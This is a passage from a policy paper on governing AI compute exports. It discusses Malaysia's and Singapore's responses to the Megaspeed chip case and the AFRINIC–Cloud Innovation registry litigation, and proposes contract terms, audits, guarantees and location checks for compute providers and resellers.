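A host state can enter a data centre on its territory, but Malaysia's response to the American blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other companies was milder. On 24 November 2026 the trade ministry said its investment agency, Mida, would notify all data centre operators. Malaysiakini's *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (2026) calls this an order, but the ministry's statement, quoted in The Straits Times' *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, describes it as "advising them not to host, lease space to, (or) provide services to" the seven.

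An operator with one of the seven as a tenant does not break the law by ignoring the advice. If it follows the advice and ends the lease early, the tenant may sue, and the operator would have no legal order to cite in its defence. It would have to rely on its contract covering the case. The ministry also promised action against anyone who had broken the law, but Malaysia's main control on these chips requires a permit to move them out of the country and does not forbid hosting them.

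Advice may still be enough, because operators want to keep buying American chips and borrowing from banks. The government also has reasons to avoid a stronger measure. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times. A formal order based only on a foreign blacklist would worry investors from China, one of Malaysia's largest sources of foreign investment. A Malaysian law allowing a short suspension, based on evidence that officials had checked themselves, would give operators more certainty and tenants a way to object.

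### Singapore's complaint about American help

Host states also need help from abroad. In the Megaspeed investigation, Singapore's police could not tell from documents in Singapore where the servers went after Malaysia. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, they wanted information about Super Micro, which gave them only limited cooperation. Police and prosecutors asked the US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025. From September, the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. In November 2026 the ministry said publicly that Singapore had received "limited information or assistance".

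Super Micro disputes its part in this, saying it has engaged with all of Singapore's requests and that Megaspeed was never its customer, according to The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore's AI chips probe?* Asked for comment, the Justice Department referred to its March 2026 announcement of the arrest of Super Micro's co-founder and two others, and the FBI did not respond, The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* reports. The arrests suggest one possible explanation, since prosecutors often refuse to share evidence while preparing a case. The two governments have agreed to keep talking but have disclosed no next steps.

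The delay may have hurt both countries. Singapore impounded the passport of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, in June 2025 and returned it eight months later, after concluding that it had too little evidence over the declarations. She left the same day, and Singapore has barred her from returning. The other six people under investigation have stayed out of Singapore since the investigation began. Coordination was also poor from the start. Singapore had been investigating Megaspeed for four months when an American inspection revealed that the United States was interested in the company too.

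A government that wants host states to act on its blacklist should be ready to answer their questions. The two sides could agree in advance on a contact office, a deadline and a standard set of records to share, such as serial numbers, invoices and delivery addresses. Most of these are sales records, so an agency could often release them without exposing an informant or an undercover operation.

### AFRINIC and Cloud Innovation

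A registry can also take back what it has registered. The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), a private non-profit company in Mauritius that allocates internet addresses in Africa and the Indian Ocean, tried this and nearly ceased to function. *AfriNIC* (Barhoumi, Yara and colleagues, 2026), a student research project based on interviews and documents, stresses that AFRINIC has no international immunity, so its opponents can sue it in the local courts like any other company.

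Starting in 2013, AFRINIC allocated 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company that the Chinese entrepreneur Lu Heng had registered in Seychelles. Seychelles is in AFRINIC's region, so the company had a suitable registered address regardless of what it did elsewhere. IPv4 addresses are an older type that has become scarce and valuable. According to the Internet Governance Project, Cloud Innovation paid about $10,000 a year in fees and leased addresses to customers for $2 to $3 each a year. Leasing all of them would bring in $12.6 million to $18.9 million a year.

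AFRINIC (2022) says that in June 2020 it asked Cloud Innovation to explain breaches of its contract, and that it began the contractual procedure in March 2021. It claimed that the company was using the addresses for purposes outside the contract. In its breach letter, AFRINIC (2021) demanded details of how the company used them, for which services and in which countries. The American address registry had also concluded from routing patterns that the overwhelming majority of the addresses were in use outside Africa, according to an opinion piece, CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses*. Routing patterns show which networks announce an address, which is good but imperfect evidence of where its users are.

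Cloud Innovation responded in *Litigations and Supreme Court Orders concerning AFRINIC* (2021). It insisted that it had always followed the law and AFRINIC's policies, and accused the registry of acting in bad faith. It also said it had to protect hundreds of customers and hundreds of millions of end users. Those figures are the company's own, but revoking the addresses would certainly have disrupted people who had no part in the dispute.

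In July 2021 AFRINIC moved to terminate Cloud Innovation's membership. On 13 July a judge barred it from doing so and from reclaiming the company's IP addresses, and two days later AFRINIC's chief executive promised the court to comply. On 23 July another order froze up to $50 million in AFRINIC's bank accounts as security for Cloud Innovation's claim for damages. The Supreme Court of Mauritius lifted the freeze that October, as Jeune Afrique reported in *La Cour suprême mauricienne lève le gel des comptes d'Afrinic*. Even if a registry gets such a freeze lifted, it can be harmed in the meantime because it still has to pay its staff.

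AFRINIC had counted more than 25 lawsuits from Lu and his associates by August 2022. Not all the claims against it were frivolous, since it lost at least one important ruling. ITWeb reports that the Supreme Court found AFRINIC had illegally withdrawn an undertaking it had given in court. Cloud Innovation also won an injunction in Seychelles, but Mauritius had not recognised it when AFRINIC compiled its *Court Cases*.

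AFRINIC had no functioning board from 2022. Litigation blocked elections, and when the board could no longer reach a quorum, a court appointed an outside receiver to run the registry. Some of the damage was AFRINIC's own doing. In anonymous interviews with Barhoumi and colleagues, people described unclear bylaws, a chief executive's contract that ran out with no successor ready, and staff who had improperly allocated addresses before the dispute. These are allegations, but they fit the registry's later difficulties.

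In June 2025 the Supreme Court of Mauritius allowed AFRINIC's board election to go ahead. It rejected a challenge from ICANN, which coordinates internet names and addresses worldwide, partly because ICANN had no standing, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius resolved AFRINIC's governance turmoil?* (2025). That election was annulled, as ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025) recounts, and Cloud Innovation then petitioned the court to wind up the registry and appoint a liquidator of its choice. Members elected a board in September 2025.

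AFRINIC's dispute is still unresolved. Otieno, in *A hidden layer beneath Africa's digital future*, writes on the registry's behalf that it is completing its return to self-governance and will have a new chief executive from January 2027. The receivership had not ended by late October 2026, according to CircleID's *Who Still Governs Africa's Internet Resources?*. In May 2026 the court let ICANN join the winding-up case, which may come up again in February 2027. The February date comes from an unnamed judge quoted in CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*, and no published order confirms it.

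*Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026) reports that the receiver has asked Mauritius's companies registrar to remove Cloud Innovation from the list of AFRINIC's members. Cloud Innovation replies that a court order of June 2025 requires the entry. More than five years after AFRINIC tried to take the addresses back, Cloud Innovation apparently still holds them.

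### What a registry needs before it revokes

Under AFRINIC's contract, IP addresses are not property, the holder may use them only for the need it declared, and a holder in breach must remedy it or return the addresses, according to CircleID's *Africa Is Not a Digital Quarry*. But deciding whether a changed use still meets the declared need takes judgement, and a judge may want to let the holder keep the addresses until that is decided. A compute registry would have a stronger case if the breach were one that a court could verify from a few documents, such as a leasing firm's failure to name the user of its 800 chips within 30 days of a request.

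The registry also needs enough money to last until the case ends. If Cloud Innovation spent only a tenth of its potential income on lawyers, it would spend at least $1.2 million a year, more than a hundred times what it paid in fees. Large compute providers have far more to spend. A registry that depends on fees from the companies it oversees should have a reserve or a government guarantee before it sends the first notice, because its accounts may be frozen within days.

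Legal protection should stop a single opponent from disabling the registry while still letting a court correct the registry's mistakes. A statute could send challenges to one tribunal with a fixed timetable and prevent claimants from freezing the money that pays for daily operations. Complete immunity would go too far, because a registry can itself act wrongly, as AFRINIC did when it broke a promise to a court. A government department already has most of this protection, since nobody can petition to wind it up. That is a good reason for the state to keep the power to revoke even if it pays a private company to maintain the register.

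A registry should also try milder measures before revoking an entry. It can first mark the entry as disputed and refuse to register more chips for the leasing firm that holds it, which puts pressure on the firm without cutting off its customers. If it must revoke the entry, it should give those customers time to move. AFRINIC's attempt to end Cloud Innovation's whole membership at once gave the company a strong case for an emergency injunction, because the harm to its customers would have been immediate and difficult to reverse.

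## Writing the terms of delegation

AFRINIC might have avoided some of its trouble if its rules had established in advance what would happen to Cloud Innovation's customers during a dispute. Such rules can be written into a law, a licence or a contract, and the choice affects who can enforce them. A law binds companies within the state's jurisdiction, and a licence binds the company that holds it. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so an authority normally can't enforce a term between the leasing firm and the affiliate unless the contract or a law allows it.

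A signature proves little by itself. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warns data centres not to take "false comfort" in boilerplate clauses and self-certifications, which cannot outweigh other signs of a violation. In July 2025 an exporter settled with BIS for $140 million over violations it had reason to know about. A useful term therefore requires something an outsider can check, such as a customer file or the suspension of an account. A lawyer would need to adapt the sample wordings below.

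### Keeping somebody responsible

> The provider may pay another company to check customers, keep records or answer the authority. If that company fails to do so, the provider is responsible.

This term deals with cases like that of the broker in country E, who kept no records while the leasing firm broke no rule. FATF Recommendation 17 applies the same principle to banks. Heim and colleagues divide a compute provider's public role into securing the machines, keeping records, verifying customers and enforcing rules. A provider can hire help with all four, but it should keep its own technical means of cutting off a user, because a reseller that has broken the rules may not want to close its customer's account. Supervising resellers will cost money, which some providers will recover through higher prices, while others will stop dealing with their smallest resellers.

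> The provider names a senior employee who can release customer records and suspend an account without asking anyone else, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

Korean subsidiaries that "have no authority" would not meet this term. Nvidia has announced a chief compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Access to the board helps a compliance officer when a sales manager wants to keep a customer. The main drawback is the risk of mistakes, since wrongly suspending the affiliate's 800 chips would waste about $38,000 of computing a day at $2 per chip per hour. The officer should be personally liable only for knowingly false answers, because broader liability would lead sensible people to refuse the job.

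### Passing the terms down the chain

> A reseller includes these terms in every contract under which it resells the service. Only one reseller may stand between the provider and the user of a large cluster.

The first sentence is a flow-down clause, which requires each buyer to impose the same duties on its own customers. The US remote access rule's warning about later changes of use is a weak version of such a clause, because a reseller that only rents out computing time probably doesn't have to pass the warning on.

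The one-reseller limit would put some honest brokers out of business, especially in small markets where a local firm buys through a regional one. An exception could allow a second reseller if the provider records the user's name before the rental starts. The limit would not work for model access, because a router can choose a new supplier for every request.

Morgan Lewis notes that companies in China may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that US export controls apply to them. It suggests that each party instead promise to give the other the accurate information it needs to comply with its own laws. The affiliate in the invented chain could probably sign that. Because the wording is vague, the parties could attach a list of the facts it covers, such as the identity of the ultimate parent and the number of chips.

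### Records and deadlines

> The reseller keeps a record of each user's name, ultimate parent company, number of chips rented and rental dates for five years after the rental ends. It also keeps a copy of the record with a custodian in a country whose courts will enforce the authority's requests.

Without this term, the only record of a user may be in a country that has no reason to help. The files are small, so storing them costs almost nothing, but the legal work of sending personal data abroad costs more. Keeping a second copy also creates another place from which the data could be stolen.

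> Within 72 hours of a request, each company names either the user or its own customer and passes the request on. All companies in the chain answer within ten days.

The 72-hour limit comes from NIS2's rule on domain names. Without an overall limit, four companies could each take 72 hours in turn, for a total of 12 days, even though each met its deadline. These deadlines require each company to have somebody on duty at weekends, and hurried answers will sometimes be wrong. A company that corrects an honest mistake within a week should pay no penalty.

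### Audits and notice of changes

> Once a year, the authority sends an auditor with no more than a day's notice. The auditor picks 30 rentals at random, and the provider produces the customer file, the bill and the access log for each one.

If one file in ten is defective, the chance that a sample of 30 contains none is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If only one in a hundred is defective, the chance is about 74 per cent. The auditor should therefore also check every large cluster.

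Short notice is important for inspections. The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, lists "periodic" on-site audits among the methods it would accept. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a company can remove the evidence before an inspection it expects. Rehman has no legal training, but the dummy servers described in the Super Micro indictment support the point.

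An auditor who needs five days a year at an illustrative $2,000 a day costs $10,000 a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the $14 million that 800 chips bring in, but 5 per cent of the revenue of a host that earns $200,000.

> The customer gives notice before it uses the machines for somebody else, and within five working days after its ultimate parent changes.

The duty to report changes in ownership or use covers a customer that passes every check in January but is working for a different owner by June. The deadlines for reporting the two kinds of change differ because a listed company often can't disclose a takeover in advance, whereas a customer chooses when to change its use. The three months that NIS2 allows for updating an entry would be long enough to complete a training run. The main burden falls on the provider, which has to reassess the rental after each notice.

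### Guarantees and handover

A provider or reseller based abroad lodges a bank guarantee worth one month's fees before a large rental begins. The authority may draw on it to collect a final fine or to pay for moving other customers.

One month's fees for 800 chips are about $1.17 million, so a bank guarantee of that amount would cost about $23,000 a year if the bank charged 2 per cent annually. The guarantee would give the authority some money to collect, which the regulators that fined Clearview never had. Similarly, large oil tankers must carry insurance against pollution damage. For compute, insurance is weaker than a guarantee because insurers usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

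> When the provider receives a written order, it suspends only the account named in the order. If the authority closes a reseller, the provider serves the reseller's other customers directly for 30 days while they move.

Thirty days should be enough to move the data. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send in about 13 minutes. A petabyte of training data would take about nine days. Finding hundreds of available chips elsewhere could take longer. The provider also has to serve customers it may never have checked.

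General Prohibition 10 of the US export rules bars anyone from using, storing, financing or servicing a controlled item while knowing that somebody has broken export rules in connection with it. If the chips reached the data hall illegally, the provider could break the law by keeping them running for innocent customers, and no contract can protect it from that. So BIS would have to authorise the 30 days when it orders the closure.

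### Tested terms and new ones

Most of these terms already operate in some other field, although that does not show that they would work as well for compute.

| Term | Where it operates | Status for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Provider stays responsible | Banking | In the US proposal of 2024, in part |
| Named officer | US laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens | Some companies do it voluntarily |
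| Flow-down clause | EU data protection, for subcontractors | The US rule requires a warning from whoever delivers the chips |
| Limit of one reseller | No clear precedent | Proposal |
| Records within reach; 72-hour answers | EU domain names | Proposal |
| Independent audit | Ship surveys, with mixed results | Proposal for customer files |
| Notice of changes | EU and New York registers | US rules already require a licence for some changes of use |
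| Guarantee or insurance | Oil tankers | Proposal |
| Orderly handover | Representatives for medical devices | Proposal |

Under the January 2026 policy on sales to China, American chip licences already require a third party in the United States to test each product and verify its performance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The testing does not cover the customer.

### Matching the terms to the risk

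Some terms should apply only to customers above a certain TPP threshold. The thresholds below are suggestions, and they apply to the combined TPP of all accounts with the same ultimate parent, so that a customer can't stay in a lower tier by using several affiliates.

| | Small users | Ordinary business customers | Large training clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 8 H100s (about 127,000 TPP) | Up to 126 H100s (just under 2 million TPP) | Anything larger |
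| Identity | Payment details | Company, owners and ultimate parent | The same, confirmed with documents, and any end users |
| Records | Ordinary billing records | Five years, with the seller | Five years, with a copy held by a custodian |
| Audit | None | Random sample | Every rental |
| Guarantee | None | None | One month's fees |
| If the reseller closes | Ordinary notice | 30 days of service | 30 days and a written plan for moving |

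The AI Diffusion Rule's yearly allowance would have applied to each recipient, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), so a group with four affiliates could perhaps have received four times the allowance.

Volume is a poor guide to risk in model access, because the resale networks that Anthropic described spread their requests over thousands of accounts. Anyone who resells model access should therefore meet at least the middle tier's requirements, however little they sell.

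### Trusted operators

Under a trusted-operator scheme, most checks happen before the first delivery. BIS created one for data centres in October 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Exporters could then ship to an approved data centre without applying for a licence each time (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). According to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*, four US departments had to approve an operator, and the host government might have to give assurances about security and agree to on-site reviews.

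The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the scheme into two types of approval. Companies from the United States and certain allies could seek a single approval for data centres in most of the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and those allied countries. Other companies could seek approval for particular places, up to a set size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) found that companies from "middle tier" countries, such as India and Poland, would be at a significant disadvantage without that approval.

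BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The remote access rule of November 2026 then removed the data centre scheme as well. BIS gave no separate reason for this in its summary of the rule, even though the scheme was older than the Diffusion Rule. BIS probably dropped the scheme because it had become part of the Diffusion Rule. If so, its withdrawal is weak evidence about trusted operators in general, since much of the protest was about ranking countries and rationing their access. A narrower version of the scheme may survive in the Emirati exception that Holland & Knight reports.

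Nvidia now runs something similar. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reports that cloud companies in the region must join its chip monitoring programme to become official partners. But a company can keep its partner status after the facts that justified it have changed. Nvidia admitted Megaspeed to a partner programme in 2023 and stopped selling to the company in 2025. Approval should therefore expire after about two years, and sooner if the operator's ownership changes. A review can verify an operator's security and procedures on the day it takes place, but the operator must keep checking its customers if later ones are to be identified.

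### Verifying where the chips are

Congress may soon require checks that exported chips have not moved. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off, and it let the commerce secretary waive some requirements. By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

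The most demanding method is a "ping", in which a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a unique secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away, because the signal had to travel both ways. If a server in Singapore received such a reply from a chip in Johor, this would show that the chip was not in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. A dishonest owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. However, somebody who extracted the key could answer from another machine, and an indirect network route can make an honest owner's chip seem farther away than it is.

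In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that Nvidia could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

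On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, though it doesn't show how well the software resists a dishonest operator. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on each server sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. The two newest chip generations can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The affiliate's 800 H100s belong to the generation before those, so they would lack that proof.

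The software covers more than 100,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $40,000 each, Megaspeed's reported imports would buy more chips than that. Jacobs notes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot switch a chip off. TechRadar found no disclosed penalty for operators that refuse to install it. Before the new requirement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive every customer's location data. A lease could fill part of this gap by requiring the owner to send location reports to the authority and to admit an inspector if a chip sends no location report for a week.

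A chip's location does not show who is using it. All 800 chips could correctly report every hour that they are in country C while the affiliate used them to train a model for its parent.

### Recognising another country's checks

A provider with customers in ten countries might have to satisfy ten sets of rules. Under mutual recognition, country D would accept a customer check that country B's authority had supervised. Customs authorities already do this for trusted traders, and the United States and the EU have recognised each other's trusted traders since 2012. No such agreement seems to exist for compute customers, so this is a proposal. A recognised check could establish that a supervised company had checked the customer against a known standard, but not what the customer does with the chips.

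If member countries accepted one another's identity checks, impostors could apply wherever the checks were weakest. Suppose nine countries detect 95 per cent of false identities and a tenth detects 60 per cent. An impostor who knows this will apply in the tenth, and the other nine will accept the result. Members would therefore need to test one another's checks and be able to suspend recognition of one country without ending the agreement. They could begin by recognising checks on ordinary business customers, and keep doing their own checks for large clusters until they had some test results.

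### Protected customer records

Providers would object less to keeping a copy of their customer files abroad if nobody there could browse it. The leasing firm could encrypt the affiliate's file and deposit it in escrow with a custodian. The firm would split the key into three parts, keep one, and give one each to the authority and a court. Any two parts would open the file, so the authority could open it with the court's agreement even if the firm refused, but not alone. Domain name registrars already deposit customer data so that another registrar can take over if one fails. Both the deposit and the split key are still proposals for compute.

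The leasing firm could also give the authority a hash, a short code calculated from the file, so that the authority could detect any later change to the file. The hash would still match if the encrypted file had contained a false name from the start, so an auditor would still have to open some files and check them.

Codes could also help detect customers that split a rental among several providers. Each provider would use the same secret key to turn the ultimate parent's company number into a code, and send the code and the customer's TPP to a clearing house. If the affiliate rented 700 H100s from each of three firms, the clearing house would see one code with a total of 33,247,200 TPP, and the authority would have a reason to ask for the name. The clearing house must not have the key, because it could then encode every known company number and identify the customers. The method fails if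 the affiliate names a different parent to each firm.

None of this shows what a customer is running. Heim and colleagues say that "confidential computing" might eventually let customers prove facts about their work without exposing code or data, but that it needs more research.

### Who signs in the invented chain

The terms would fit into five documents.

| Document | Who gives or signs it | Main contents |
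|---|---|---|
| Colocation contract | Operator (country C) and leasing firm (country B) | Serial numbers, access for inspectors, duty to name the lessee |
| Lease | Leasing firm and affiliate (country A) | Ultimate parent, training records, notice of changes, suspension |
| Parent's undertaking | Developer (covered country) | Proof of ownership, permission for the affiliate to answer |
| Model resale contract | Affiliate and reseller (country D) | Users' names, an account number on each request, handover |
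| Bank guarantees | Banks of the leasing firm and the affiliate | Money that authorities in countries C and D can collect |

These documents would not replace an American licence, and the leasing firm might still have to end the rental if BIS refused one. The defence package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions on remote access by Chinese companies, so the lease should let the parties amend its terms if the law changes.

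Suppose the authority in country C asks again whether the 800 chips trained a model last month, and for whom. The operator names the leasing firm within 72 hours and passes the request on. The leasing firm names the affiliate and its parent, and reports the hours of use. The affiliate then has until the tenth day to produce the training record, which identifies the model. If it refuses, the leasing firm can suspend its account. The record could still be false, but the authority can check it against the reported hours and the power readings.

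In country D, an official looking for the person who used the model to write malicious software would need to approach only the reseller. The reseller has the customers' names, and its contract would entitle it to obtain the text of a suspicious request from the affiliate. The account number links the request to a customer's name. If the customer had used a stolen identity, the official could still start with the false name and the payment record.

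Neither authority could tell from these documents whether the affiliate had rented more chips elsewhere. To find out, they would need the clearing house or a similar system.

### Objections and replies

Small cloud companies have good reason to fear fixed costs. Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, of which 9,700 are small users, 280 are ordinary businesses and 20 rent large clusters. At the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate of $39 per check, checking the 280 businesses would cost $10,920. If a full investigation cost $5,000, investigating the 20 largest customers would add $100,000, which their fees could easily cover. Tiered checks would remove most of this concern for such a company. They help less when a small company has to set up the whole system for a single large customer.

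Trade secrets are harder to protect, because an auditor or custodian may leak them, and encryption does not help once someone has opened the file. The authority can limit the damage from a leak by asking for little information. It needs the user's name and parent company, the number of chips and the dates, but rarely the price or the customer's code.

The objection that such rules favour large American providers is strong. Heim and colleagues expect their measures to have only a limited effect on competition, because they would apply only to very large providers and customers. That reply does not cover rules that depend on nationality, such as the American companies' exemption from the five-country licence requirement. Nvidia's software requirement also applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. US courts can reach an American parent more easily, which justifies some difference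 in treatment, but having an American parent does not show who a provider's customers are. The same terms should apply to every provider of the same size.

Host states may see the terms as an extension of American law, and the withdrawn trusted-operator scheme gave them some reason to. Under that scheme, an approved foreign company and its parents and subsidiaries had to follow US rules on outbound investment as if they were American, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with measures that include a lower standing in the US export control system. A host state can keep control by writing the terms into its own law and having its own officials receive foreign requests and issue the orders. This is slower, and the host may sometimes refuse, but a data centre is more likely to obey an order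 from the government that can enter its building.

Customers may also move to suppliers outside the regime, which is why Heim and colleagues consider adoption by many countries essential. Few would leave because of cost alone. If the audit, guarantee and extra staff time came to $100,000 a year for the 800 chips, that would be about 0.7 per cent of the rent. A customer that wants secrecy may leave whatever the cost, and may be the one the authority most wants to identify. However, it will have few other suppliers to choose from if it needs hundreds of advanced chips.
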